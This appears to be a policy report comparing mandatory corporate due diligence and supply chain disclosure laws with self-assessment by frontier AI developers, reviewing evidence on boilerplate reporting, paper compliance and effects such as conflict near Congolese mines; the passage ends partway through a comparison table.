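# What mandatory corporate due diligence laws reveal about frontier AI self-assessment

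## What do due diligence laws require, and why compare them with frontier AI?

Corporate due diligence laws deal with harm that large companies cause or profit from, often at a distance, such as forced labour in a supplier's factory or a river poisoned by a mine. California and the US Congress passed the first of the current generation of laws in 2010, and the United Kingdom, France, Australia, Norway, Germany and the European Union followed. Some of these laws only require a company to report what it does about such harm, while others require it to act. Under nearly all of them, the company itself is the first to judge how serious its risks are and whether its response is good enough.

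Since 2024, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have passed rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that take a similar approach. Developers write their own safety documents, test their own models and report the results. These rules are too new to have much of a record. The supply chain laws have a longer record, dating back to January 2012 in California, and together they have applied to thousands of companies.

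### What due diligence means

In this report, due diligence is the process by which a company looks for harm it may cause or contribute to, acts on what it finds, and reports on both. In business generally, the term means a buyer's investigation before a purchase. The meaning used here comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles create no new legal obligations, but later lawmakers borrowed heavily from them.

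Due diligence begins with identifying harm. Before a company enters a new market or takes on a new supplier, and at intervals afterwards, it should work out who could be harmed and how, asking those people directly where it can. It should then prevent or mitigate the harm, and the action required depends on its role. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage (its power to change another firm's conduct) to reduce what remains. Cases are harder when a company is linked to the harm only through a business relationship. If a supplier locks the fire exits in its factory, a clothing brand that had no part in the decision should still press the supplier to unlock them. If that fails, the brand should consider leaving, after weighing how that would affect the workers.

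The company should also track whether its measures work, drawing on the views of affected people, and report enough for an outsider to judge whether its response was adequate. Where it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help to provide a remedy. The UN text treats remedy as separate from due diligence, but Norway and the EU later made it part of the due diligence duty.

Due diligence concerns risks to other people, so a company may run it through its ordinary risk management only if that system looks beyond dangers to the company itself. The effort should vary with the size of the firm and the severity of the possible harm. The United Nations warned companies not to assume that due diligence alone would absolve them of liability.

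### Report-only and duty-to-act laws

A report-only law requires a company to publish what it does about a risk but does not require it to act on that risk. The clearest case is section 54 of the UK Government's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2015). Each year a company must publish the steps it took to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains, or a statement that it took none. The act suggests six topics for the statement, all optional.

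California is stricter about content. According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a company must address five topics, but it need only disclose "to what extent, if any," it makes an effort on each. The Australian Government's *Modern Slavery Act 2018* (2018) has a longer compulsory list, which includes how the company assesses whether its actions work. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, is a borderline report-only law. It concerns minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, where the trade has financed armed groups. Companies that use these minerals must investigate their origin to file the report, but they may go on buying them.

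A duty-to-act law requires a company to carry out due diligence as well as report on it. France led the way with *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017), which requires large companies to produce an annual vigilance plan. The plan must contain a map of serious risks, regular assessments of subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to reduce risk or prevent serious harm, an alert system, and a way of monitoring whether the measures work. The company must also put the plan into effect.

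Norway and Germany followed in 2021 with the Norwegian Government's *Transparency Act* and the Bundestag's *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains*. The EU's version is a directive, which member states must write into their own laws. The European Parliament's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* summarises the version adopted in 2024. The table gives the German and EU laws in their original form.

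| Law | Who it covers | What the company must do | What it must publish | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Supply Chains Act (2010), report-only | Retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state, with worldwide receipts above $100 million | Nothing beyond the disclosure | How far, if at all, it verifies supply chains, audits suppliers, demands certificates from them, holds staff to account and trains them | State Attorney General, by injunction |
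| US, Dodd-Frank section 1502 (2010), report-only | Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for their products | Investigate the minerals' origin for the report; no duty to stop buying | An annual filing on origin and, where the minerals may come from the region, on its checks along the supply chain | Securities and Exchange Commission |
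| UK, Modern Slavery Act, section 54 (2015), report-only | Businesses operating in the UK with turnover of £36 million or more | Nothing beyond the statement | The steps it took during the year, or that it took none | Secretary of State, by injunction |
| Australia, Modern Slavery Act (2018), report-only | Entities based or operating in Australia with revenue of at least A$100 million | Nothing beyond the statement | Its structure, risks and actions, and how it assesses their effectiveness | Minister, who can request an explanation or correction and name companies that do not respond |
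| France, duty of vigilance law (2017), duty-to-act | Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries | Draw up a vigilance plan and carry it out | The plan and a report on its implementation | Anyone with a legal interest, through the courts |
| Norway, Transparency Act (2021), duty-to-act | Companies that exceed two of three limits: NOK 70 million in sales, NOK 35 million in assets, 50 full-time staff | Due diligence, including help with remedy | An annual account, plus answers to written questions from any member of the public | Consumer Authority |
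| Germany, supply chain act (2021), duty-to-act | Companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, or 1,000 from 2024 | Nine duties, among them a yearly risk analysis, preventive measures and a complaints procedure | An annual report on risks, measures and their effectiveness | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control |
| EU, due diligence directive (2024), duty-to-act | EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover; foreign companies with that turnover in the EU | Due diligence along the chain of activities, including remedy | A public account of its due diligence | National authorities, and injured people through the courts |

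The EU has since narrowed its directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and Germany's governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to keep only a few large companies under its act (van Rinsum, 2026, *Reformpaket der Koalition*).

Enforcement powers are sometimes narrower than the duties they enforce. The Norwegian Consumer Authority can order a company to carry out due diligence and fine it for ignoring the order. But it can penalise past breaches only if the company has repeatedly failed to report or to answer questions properly. Australia's minister can publicly name a company that ignores a request for an explanation, but under the act any explanation counts as compliance with the request.

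### Why lawmakers left the assessment to the company

The laws contain little open argument for self-assessment. Most of the reasoning has to be read off their design.

A company knows its suppliers, its contracts and the prices it pays, while a regulator starts out knowing none of this. The German act reflects this imbalance by letting its regulator demand both the documents a company holds and information the company could obtain from suppliers under existing contracts. The company also controls how its business responds. In its official notes to section 54, the UK Government justified board approval of statements by saying that senior managers are "best placed to implement changes in the business".

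Supply chains are also too large to inspect. The United Nations acknowledged that even a company may find it unreasonably difficult to check every entity in a long chain, and it advised firms to start where the risk of harm is greatest. A regulator faces the same problem for every company at once. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australian Government announces details of modern slavery reporting requirement* put the number of entities above Australia's threshold at about 3,000, each with its own suppliers. Many of those suppliers are abroad, where the regulator has no powers. For example, a German official may enter a company's offices in Hamburg and read its files, but has no right to do so at a spinning mill in Tamil Nadu.

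The laws also cover many kinds of firms. A rule that suits a supermarket would make little sense for a bank or a chemicals group, so lawmakers wrote flexible standards. Under the German act, what counts as appropriate depends on the nature of the company's business, its influence over whoever is directly responsible, the likely severity and probability of the harm, and the company's own part in causing it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) similarly requires measures that match the severity and likelihood of the harm and are reasonably available to the company. The company is the first to apply these tests to the facts.

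These are good reasons, but the knowledge that makes a company the best-placed assessor also makes a careless or self-serving assessment hard for anyone else to detect. A company that looks hard for problems may also have to pay to fix them. The German act even offers a small reward for finding nothing, because a company that reports no risks or violations, and explains this plausibly, may leave out the rest of the report's required detail. Lawmakers were aware of the difficulty. California requires a company to disclose when it verified its supply chain without a third party, or when its supplier audits were not independent and unannounced. British guidance, which UNODC's *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act* quotes, left it to consumers, investors and campaign groups to put pressure on companies that do too little. That approach depends on readers being able to tell from the companies'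 statements which ones have done too little.

### The same reasoning in AI law

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main laws covering these companies are the EU's AI Act (2024), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025), and each sets its threshold by computing power, revenue or both. Much of the new regime depends on the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what results would trigger safeguards, and who decides. The developer then applies the framework to its own models, producing a self-assessment, which is a judgement of risk or compliance by the company whose product or conduct is in question.

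The case for this arrangement closely resembles the case for letting companies assess their own supply chains. A developer has the model, the training data and the unreleased versions, and it employs many of the people who know how to test them. There are few developers to inspect, but inspection is still difficult because a general-purpose model can do so many different things. A fixed list of tests would soon go out of date, because new models acquire abilities that its writers did not foresee. The same objection applies too, since an outsider who cannot see the test results has little basis for disputing the developer's conclusions.

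### What the record can and cannot settle

The older laws therefore offer a test of a method that AI lawmakers have adopted. Did self-assessed duties change what companies did or mainly produce paperwork, and why? The second outcome is called paper compliance, in which a company meets a law's formal requirements without changing the conduct lawmakers wanted to change.

*Effectiveness of mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence* (2024) reviews research on duty-to-act laws. The review, by the Modern Slavery and Human Rights Policy and Evidence Centre, a British research body, found very little empirical work on whether the laws prevent or remedy abuse. It rated the general quality of the evidence as relatively low because so few studies had measured effects. Most of the material was legal analysis, conceptual papers, and reports from campaign groups and industry. The reviewers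 suggested that evidence was scarce because the laws were too recent, there had been little investment in monitoring them, and outcomes are hard to measure.

Some of that gap exists because the review covered only publications in English, while two of the most important laws are French and German. Timing explains more of it. The German duties began to apply only in 2023, and even on the original timetable no company had to comply with the EU directive before July 2027.

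The reviewers also separated three meanings of "effective": compliance with the law, change in business behaviour, and reduction of modern slavery. A French company could publish a complete vigilance plan without changing how it buys. It could also change its behaviour by dropping its riskiest suppliers, yet leave the workers there no better off. The centre's cautious view was that the laws may raise awareness, improve disclosure and push companies to adopt due diligence procedures, especially companies that lagged when the practice was voluntary.

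The Modern Slavery PEC linked compliance to state monitoring, liability and incentives. It linked changes in behaviour to clear legal duties, detailed disclosure requirements, company resources, and buyers changing their own purchasing practices as well as demanding contractual promises from suppliers. Given the kind of literature behind them, these links are closer to hypotheses than findings.

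## What did companies publish when the law required only a report?

Compliance is the easiest kind of effectiveness to check under a report-only law, because the company owes only a report, which anyone can read. Researchers in the UK, Australia and the United States have read thousands of these reports. Most of the large companies they looked at had published something, but many left out content that the law required or official guidance recommended. Much of what they wrote was boilerplate, general text that would fit almost any company.

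### The United Kingdom

For the first five years of the UK's Modern Slavery Act, a non-governmental organisation ran the only public archive of company statements. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) drew on more than 16,000 of these statements and reported that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply. The act was easy to comply with because it does not dictate what a statement must contain. The centre blamed this for statements that ignored the risks specific to a company's sector and the countries it bought from.

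The centre was campaigning for a tougher law, but researchers working for a regulator reached a similar view. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British corporate reporting, commissioned a study of 100 companies on the London Stock Exchange, all of which had to publish a statement. Young and Gad (2022), in *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK 2022*, found that 12 had not. They scored the statements on the six topics in the official guidance, counting only full disclosure. Companies did best on their policies, where 46% gave full information, and worst on whether their measures worked, where 17% did. While 57% reported monitoring their suppliers, only 15% reported working with them to improve labour practices. Longer statements were not necessarily more informative, and some very long ones were mostly boilerplate.

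Young and Gad also read the same companies' annual reports, which directors write mainly for shareholders. Only 15% discussed modern slavery among the main risks to the business. The researchers took this as a sign that many boards treated the separate statement as a compliance exercise.

A measurable goal is harder to write as boilerplate, because readers can check the next year whether the company met it. Fewer British companies now claim to set one. When an organisation files a statement on the government's online registry, it declares which of the recommended topics the statement covers, including key performance indicators. The number of organisations declaring such indicators fell from 8,456 for 2023 to 7,628 for 2025, although declarations on every other topic rose, according to the Home Office's *Data about the modern slavery statement registry*. For every 100 organisations that declared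 due diligence, the number that declared indicators fell from 78 to 57.

Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* (2025) describes the same fall, from over three-quarters of companies in 2023 to just over half in 2024–25. The law firm suggested that companies feared bad publicity if abuses later came to light, and that political retreat in the EU and the US had left them unsure what anyone would expect of them. It also noted that a company that finds forced labour is supposed to stay and help fix it, which is expensive and may discourage companies from looking. These are informed guesses, and a change in how companies understood the question could also explain such a sudden drop.

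### Australia

Australian law lists topics that companies' statements must cover, so those statements offer some evidence on whether such a list prevents empty reporting. *Broken Promises* (Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) followed 102 companies that bought from four high-risk industries: garments from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand, and fruit and vegetables from Australia. The team, from universities and campaign groups, compared each company's first statement with its second. It found 92 second statements and gave a score of zero to three companies that admitted missing the deadline.

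Of these 95 companies, 66% left out at least one compulsory topic, down from 77% the year before. The sample was deliberately drawn from risky industries. When the government checked all statements, it found lower rates of non-compliance, 41% in the first year and 28% in the second.

Companies often said little even when they addressed the topic. Among those buying garments from China, 72% did not mention the possible forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, despite years of press coverage. Dinshaw and colleagues acknowledged that companies may have had political or commercial reasons for their silence. About 8% of the second statements largely repeated the first.

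The researchers also listed 532 promises from the first statements and looked in the second statements for signs that companies had kept them. They found none for 56%. About a third of the promises were vague, such as the clothing chain Uniqlo's "to further review suppliers", and a company could keep some of these without doing anything new. When the researchers excluded the vague and self-fulfilling promises, the share with no sign of being kept rose to 64%.

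A high score did not show that a company's suppliers were free of forced labour either, because Dinshaw and colleagues scored only what companies wrote. Ansell, which sells protective gloves, had the highest score in its sector. In August 2022 former workers at Brightway, a Malaysian supplier, sued Ansell and another buyer, Kimberly-Clark, in a US court. They alleged forced labour, including confiscated passports and working days of more than 12 hours. The court had made no findings when Dinshaw and colleagues published.

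Later evidence is more favourable. Monash University's *More companies produce quality Modern Slavery Statements, with some room for improvement* (2025) grades statements from Australia's 100 largest listed companies. The share with an A rose from 3% in 2020–21 to 58% in 2024–25, while the share with an E or F fell from 23% to 5%. This suggests some of the early failures came from inexperience, at least among large companies that expect outsiders to grade them. However, a company needs to address only 80% of the reporting requirements to get an A, and Monash University stresses that the grades do not measure a company's exposure to modern slavery.

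The official review of the act, led by the former ombudsman John McMillan, came out in May 2023, before most of that improvement. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Independent review recommends overhaul of Australia's modern slavery laws*, McMillan acknowledged a widespread view that there was "no hard evidence" of meaningful change for people in modern slavery. The review was mainly a consultation, so it is better evidence of what informed people thought than of what the act caused. Mondaq's *Breaking chains* lists 136 submissions and 496 survey responses among the review's sources.

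McMillan made 30 recommendations, including a duty to have a due diligence system and penalties for companies that file nothing or knowingly file false information. He said in the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Update on the Modern Slavery Act review* that penalising poor-quality reports would be "a step too far". Under his proposals, a company with a due diligence system could therefore still file boilerplate without penalty. The Australian Government (2024) has since agreed to 25 of the recommendations in full, in part or in principle.

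### The United States

The American conflict minerals rule requires companies to report on the origin of certain minerals, which is more specific than a statement about slavery. Smelters and refiners matter most in finding that origin because they mix ores from different places, after which nobody can trace the metal back to a mine. Unless a company knows its smelter, and so can find out where the smelter buys ore, it has little hope of learning the origin.

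When companies first filed in 2014, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 1,300 filings but had expected nearly 6,000. In *Written Statement of Jeff Schwartz*, the law professor Schwartz (2015) told Congress that the gap suggested significant non-compliance. But the SEC had based its forecast on a count of companies in the affected industries and may have overestimated.

Schwartz then read the filings of more than 200 companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. Only 20% listed countries of origin. The affected products were listed by 71%, as the rule required, but usually in terms such as "apparel" that don't help a shopper. Almost all either reported that they could not tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups or gave no clear conclusion.

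Part of the reason was how companies collected the information. About 92% sent their suppliers the same industry questionnaire. Many suppliers replied with a list of every smelter they used for any customer. The companies then argued that they could not link a particular smelter to their own products, so they did not have to name any. Schwartz thought this was a reasonable reading of the rule's wording but contrary to its purpose. He proposed that companies name every smelter in their supply chains, even those they could not match to a product.

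The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023, nine years after the first filings. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 94% of companies had carried out due diligence. Of those, 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Another 33% concluded that the minerals might have come from there, and none ruled it out. These estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. Companies made some progress at an earlier stage of the inquiry, as the share that reached a preliminary view of the minerals' origin rose from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023.

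Much of this ignorance was probably genuine. An estimated 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers from suppliers, and smugglers move large amounts of Congolese gold through neighbouring countries. But companies also had a reason to stay unsure. Under SEC staff guidance from 2014, a company needed an independent audit only if it labelled its products "DRC conflict free". No company in the sample used the label, and only seven of the 1,017 filed an audit.

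### How much a general claim tells the reader

In all three countries, many more companies made a general claim than gave the information a reader would need to judge it.

| Study | General claim | Detail behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Gad, UK | 70% assessed slavery risks in their supply chains | 40% gave enough information on the risks there |
| Dinshaw and colleagues, Australia | 96% mentioned risks in their supply chains | 57% identified the obvious ones |
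| Schwartz, US | About 70% checked smelters and refiners against an industry list of audited ones | 31% named their smelters and refiners |
| GAO, US | 94% carried out due diligence | 15% of those could determine whether armed groups had benefited, and all answered no |

The general claims may well be true, but careful and careless companies can both make them. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

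Suppose that, of 200 companies, 100 are careful about forced labour and 100 are careless. Before opening any reports, a reader should give each company a 50% chance of being careful. If 95 of the careful companies and 90 of the careless ones claim to have a "robust process", a company that makes the claim has a 95/185, or about 51%, chance of being careful. The reader has learned almost nothing from the claim, even if every careful company described itself honestly.

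More claims of the same kind add little. Ten equally weak, independent claims would raise the reader's belief to about 63%. In practice the claims are not independent, because a company that copies one paragraph from a template is likely to copy the rest.

A specific disclosure can be much stronger evidence that a company is careful. Suppose that 40 of 100 careful companies name the factories they buy from, and only 5 of 100 careless ones do. Then 40 of the 45 companies that name their factories, or 89%, are careful. This disclosure is hard for a careless company to imitate because it may not know which factories it buys from, and if it lists the wrong ones, a union or a journalist can find out.

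### Why companies write boilerplate

In *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Laws' Disclosure Requirements* (2025), Mark Wielga of NomoGaia, a human rights research group, tries to explain how such reports come about, drawing on more than 200 reports under the French, Norwegian and German laws. Those laws impose a duty to act, but the people who write the reports face much the same choices as their counterparts in Britain or Australia.

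Wielga argues that most companies let what they have to report determine what they do, rather than doing what the law requires and then describing it. They decide on the least that will look sufficient in a report and act accordingly, because lawmakers leave them wide discretion over their actions and outsiders rarely check them. If he is right, vague reporting rules also weaken the duty to act, and precise rules can push a company to collect information it would not otherwise have looked for.

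Vague rules also leave room for argument inside the company. Wielga imagines a human rights officer, a communications officer and a lawyer drafting a report together. All three are happy to describe the company's procedures at length, because the human rights officer can show off her work, the communications officer can share good news, and the lawyer can show the regulator that the required systems exist. But when the human rights officer wants to report the actual abuses she found, the communications officer worries about damage to the brand and the lawyer worries about an admission that someone could use in court. The lawyer wins unless the law clearly requires the information. Wielga therefore expects reports to cover process at length, risk more vaguely and harm hardly at all.

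Companies make the problem worse by reusing old text. A large company already writes about climate, diversity and workplace safety for other purposes, and a loosely worded duty lets it paste that material into its report. Governments sometimes encourage reuse. In the Australian Modern Slavery Register's *Resources*, officials say they offer no template for statements because each company should think through its own risks. But the same page has an optional template for a single report covering the UK, Australia and Canada, to reduce the administrative burden.

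The reports Wielga read mostly fit his account. French companies, which had the loosest instructions, wrote long, flattering documents padded with material from elsewhere. Norwegian reports ranged from a single page to detailed accounts, and the best came from companies that were already doing more than the law required. German companies had to answer a fixed list of questions in the regulator's own software, and those that admitted finding a risk were then asked which rights it concerned and where. Wielga found these reports much richer in content, and only under the German law did companies consistently describe actual harm.

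These ratings rest on his own judgement of detail and length, and the scene with the three employees is a thought experiment. Germany also had a regulator with power over the companies, so the questionnaire may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a list of topics does little to prevent boilerplate. Australia had such a list, and many companies covered a topic without telling readers much about it, which is harder to do when a question has a definite answer.

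### Two meanings of "risk"

Companies can also be vague by using the word "risk", which Wielga thinks covers two different things in these reports. One, which Wielga calls contingency risk, is the chance that something harmful will happen. For example, a mine in a conflict zone may employ poorly trained guards with a history of violence, who may later use excessive force.

The other is the chance that harm is already happening without the company's knowledge. When a chocolate maker reports a "risk" of child labour in its cocoa supply, children are known to work on cocoa farms, but the company does not know whether they work on the farms that supply it. Wielga calls this uncertainty risk and describes it as a statement of ignorance.

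A known risk and a lack of knowledge call for different responses. A mining company with dangerous guards can retrain or replace them. A chocolate maker that does not know which farms grow its cocoa has to find out, and until it does, it cannot tell whether its other measures are aimed at the right place. A report that lists both problems under "risks" and then describes staff training can make the lack of knowledge look like a problem under control.

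Lawyers have reason to prefer reporting uncertainty risk, since a company admits little by saying that abuse is possible somewhere in its industry. Wielga found only uncertainty risk in the French reports. Many of the American mineral filings amount to the same thing, although those companies at least said openly that they did not know.

### Theories of paper compliance

Legal scholars were writing about compliance that exists only on paper well before most of these laws existed. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec examined American rules that treat companies more leniently if they have an internal compliance programme. Courts and regulators can see that a programme exists but find it hard to tell whether it works. Krawiec argued that this gives companies an incentive to buy the appearance of compliance at the lowest price. Her theory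 predicts that companies will add policies, training and compliance staff without a matching fall in misconduct.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, in work from *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) to *Working Law* (2016). Because the law was ambiguous, employers created visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and complaints offices, to show that they were complying. Judges gradually came to treat those structures as evidence of compliance. Edelman predicts that the legal meaning of a vague duty will drift towards whatever companies already do.

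Ingrid Landau applied this idea to human rights in *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Risk of Cosmetic Compliance* (2019). Her argument implies that due diligence laws will produce a lot of paper compliance if officials check only whether the company went through the steps and workers and communities have little say in judging the result.

Lichuma (2024), in *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence (mHRDD) Laws Caught Between Rituals and Ritualism*, is more open to the possibility that companies will improve. She uses "ritual" to mean a structured duty that people perform repeatedly and may come to believe in as a norm, and "ritualism" to mean surface acceptance without commitment. A company that starts reporting only because it must could develop that belief or never move past surface acceptance. Lichuma also warns that even sincere due diligence may give companies an air of legitimacy while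 leaving untouched the business models that cause much of the harm.

The Australian statements fit Krawiec's prediction fairly well. Between the first and second years, the share of companies that reported training their staff rose from 58% to 83%, while the share that described responsible purchasing, such as paying suppliers promptly and avoiding sudden changes to orders, rose only from 19% to 20%. Companies expanded the cheap measures and barely changed their own buying. A more innocent reading is that companies start with what is easy and need more than two years to change how they buy.

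The American case shows a hint of Edelman's drift. Companies settled on an industry questionnaire and a list of audited smelters, and Schwartz advised the SEC to rewrite its rule around them. He had a good reason, since a shared system cost less than hundreds of separate investigations, and he wanted stricter disclosure in return. So the drift may sometimes improve a badly designed rule.

Lichuma's question is harder to settle from the reports alone. Monash's grades could have risen because companies had come to take forced labour more seriously, or only because they had become better at writing statements.

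## Did disclosure change what companies and their suppliers did?

A company can write a better report without treating anyone better, so researchers in economics and accounting have measured which suppliers companies used, how those suppliers treated workers, how often fighting broke out near mines, and how many miners got hurt. Disclosure laws seem to have changed conduct in several cases, sometimes without any threat of a fine. But the American conflict minerals rule may also have shifted violence from one kind of mine to another.

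### Separating a law's effect from everything else

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the law covers with the change in a similar group it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suppliers of covered companies committed 20 labour violations a year before a law and 14 a year after it, while violations by the suppliers of other companies fell from 18 to 16. The better estimate is that the law prevented four violations a year, the difference between a fall of six and a fall of two. Comparing only the covered companies' suppliers before and after the law would give an estimate of six, because it would ignore the improvement that the other group made without the law.

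The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law.

The method also gives wrong results if the law affects the comparison group. If covered companies drop their worst suppliers and uncovered companies take them on, the comparison group gets worse and the law looks more effective than it was.

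### Suppliers under California's law

California's supply chain law is a useful test because a company can comply by disclosing that it does nothing. If conduct changed under the law, fear of punishment is unlikely to be the main reason.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (She, 2022) found that covered companies did more due diligence after the law and that their suppliers' human rights performance improved. *Power to the Stakeholders*, a summary of the research published by She's university, HKU Business School, puts the improvement at 15% and also reports fewer labour-law violations by suppliers.

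The effects were stronger for companies that campaign groups were monitoring and for those with more socially minded institutional investors. They were also stronger where suppliers operated in countries with a high risk of labour abuse. This pattern supports She's explanation that outside pressure caused the effects, although companies under such pressure might have been improving faster anyway.

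She also found larger effects where the law did more to make companies' information comparable. California requires companies to cover the same five topics, so a campaigner can compare two clothing chains. This is harder in Britain, where the topics are optional.

There is some evidence that customers and investors reacted. An earlier version of She's study found that companies with more due diligence gained market share and companies with less lost it. *Mandated Social Disclosure*, a study of 105 retailers, found that share prices fell when California passed the law, and fell further for larger companies and for sellers of clothes and shoes, whose supply chains carry more risk. The researchers concluded that investors saw exposure to public criticism as a cost. Investors may also have been reacting to the expense of compliance, and a fall on the day a law passes does not show that they later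 rewarded companies for behaving well.

The 15% figure describes a company's suppliers as a group, so it doesn't show whether individual factories treated workers better. HKU Business School notes that some companies stopped buying from bad suppliers while others started buying from good ones. If a clothing brand with ten suppliers drops the two worst, its average improves even if no factory has changed how it treats anyone. The workers at the two dropped factories may now be sewing for another brand, or may have lost their jobs. Companies also disciplined suppliers for unacceptable practices, which could help workers directly, but some of the measured improvement probably comes from companies switching suppliers.

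### What companies bought under the conflict minerals rule

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) traced the effects of the conflict minerals rule from company filings to smelters and then to mining regions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Congo from here on) and its nine neighbours.

Among companies that gave the necessary detail, the average share of smelters that were certified rose from 45% in 2014 to 82% in 2018. Certified smelters had passed an industry programme's audit of whether their minerals came only from conflict-free mines. The share of companies that had, or planned, a policy of cutting off risky smelters rose from 45% in 2015 to 64% in 2017.

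Many things could have caused those trends, so Baik and colleagues tested whether public attention played a part. They counted how often people, not automated programs, downloaded each company's filing from the SEC's website. For every 100 additional downloads, a company's share of certified smelters was 1.2 percentage points higher two years later, and the company was 4.5% more likely to have a policy of cutting off risky smelters. The average filing had only 84 downloads a year, so downloads explain little of the 37-point rise in certified smelters. However, people could also read the filings elsewhere.

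Smelters stood to gain from certification. After a smelter obtained a certificate, about 23 more companies listed it in their filings than otherwise would have. The average smelter appeared in roughly 245 filings a year, so this is an increase of about a tenth.

These results probably reflect a real change in buying, but they may exaggerate its size. A smelter's presence on a company's list is weak evidence that the company bought its metal, because suppliers often list the smelters they use for all their customers. A company's certified share could also rise without any change of supplier, because its existing smelters passed their audits. The number of certified smelters in the sample grew from 64 in 2014 to 195 in 2017. The rule would still deserve credit if smelters sought certificates because customers had begun asking for them. Fewer than half of the companies named their smelters,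 and those that did may have been the more careful ones.

### Violence around the mines

Congress wanted the rule to reduce violence by cutting armed groups' income. The early research, which GAO reviewed, suggested that the law had made things worse.

In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, Parker and Vadheim (2017) studied the years before 2013 and found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians. They suggested that groups were turning to robbery to replace lost mineral income. In *More Legislation, More Violence?*, Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines. In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, Bloem (2023) estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo through 2016. Bloem also found evidence that the number of workers at tin, tantalum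 and tungsten mines fell by 42% to 51%, and suggested that miners without an income had more reason to join an armed group.

The reporting duty had these effects before anyone had filed a report because governments and companies acted early. In September 2010, two months after Congress passed the law, Congo's president banned artisanal mining (small-scale digging, mostly by hand) in the east of the country, and the ban lasted until March 2011. That year two coalitions of electronics companies announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had no link to the conflict, and the result for many miners was close to an embargo.

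Companies have also reacted early to other disclosure rules. *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (2025) examined companies facing a proposed duty to report the greenhouse gas emissions of their supply chains. The proposal alone changed their decisions, especially where disclosure would be costly or where they could easily cut foreign outsourcing.

Baik and colleagues studied what happened once companies had to file. They divided Africa into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and recorded conflicts in each from 2010 to 2019, which gave them 103,240 observations, one per square per year. In the ten countries the rule covers, they compared the change in conflict after 2014 in mining regions with the change in other regions. They did the same for the rest of Africa and subtracted one result from the other.

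The covered mining regions had about 35% fewer conflicts, relative to other regions, than the earlier pattern would have predicted. The probability of at least one conflict in a year was 3.3 percentage points lower. Conflict there also became less sensitive to rises in mineral prices, as one would expect if armed groups found it harder to sell the minerals they controlled.

However, conflict can fall relative to other regions without actually falling. Suppose that covered mining regions had ten conflicts a year both before and after the rule, while mining regions elsewhere in Africa went from ten to 14 and non-mining regions stayed the same everywhere. The three-way comparison would show four fewer conflicts a year, although nothing had changed in the covered countries. Baik and colleagues warn of a similar pattern in their own data, where conflict may have held steady in the covered mining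 regions while it grew in mining regions elsewhere. Preventing an increase would still be an achievement, but people living near the mines might not have noticed any improvement.

### GAO's findings and the SEC's objections

In October 2024 GAO reached a much less favourable conclusion, finding no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It studied 90 territories and cities there, month by month, from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared the areas the law was most likely to affect with other parts of the east, allowing for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence.

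It also found that violence spread around small gold mines. Before the law, an affected area with gold mines had about a 14% chance of a violent event in any month. In an area with the average number of gold mines, about 75, the rule was associated with a 69% increase in that chance, or roughly ten percentage points. It found no similar spread around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. A separate analysis of eight neighbouring countries found that the rule probably made no difference to violence there.

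According to GAO's summary, the SEC objected to much of this, arguing that the analysis blamed its rule for the effects of the act that required it, inferred causes from flawed statistics, and left out studies with different results. The SEC also pointed to other possible causes, including the boycott, the Congolese mining ban and a surge of violence that began in 2017.

GAO replied that the boycott and the ban were themselves responses to the law. To account for the later surge, it repeated the analysis with data only up to 2016 and still found a link between gold mines and violence. It also found the link after removing events known only from a local monitoring project, which had begun in 2017 and might have made violence look more common by recording more of it. But GAO softened its language and now describes an association between the rule and the spread of violence, where the draft had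 been more confident about cause. That change seems right, given how many other things were happening in eastern Congo.

### Why the studies disagree

The two research teams used the same database of conflicts to answer different questions. Baik and colleagues' second analysis, which covers only eastern Congo, is much closer to GAO's.

| | Baik and colleagues, Africa | Baik and colleagues, eastern Congo | GAO, eastern Congo |
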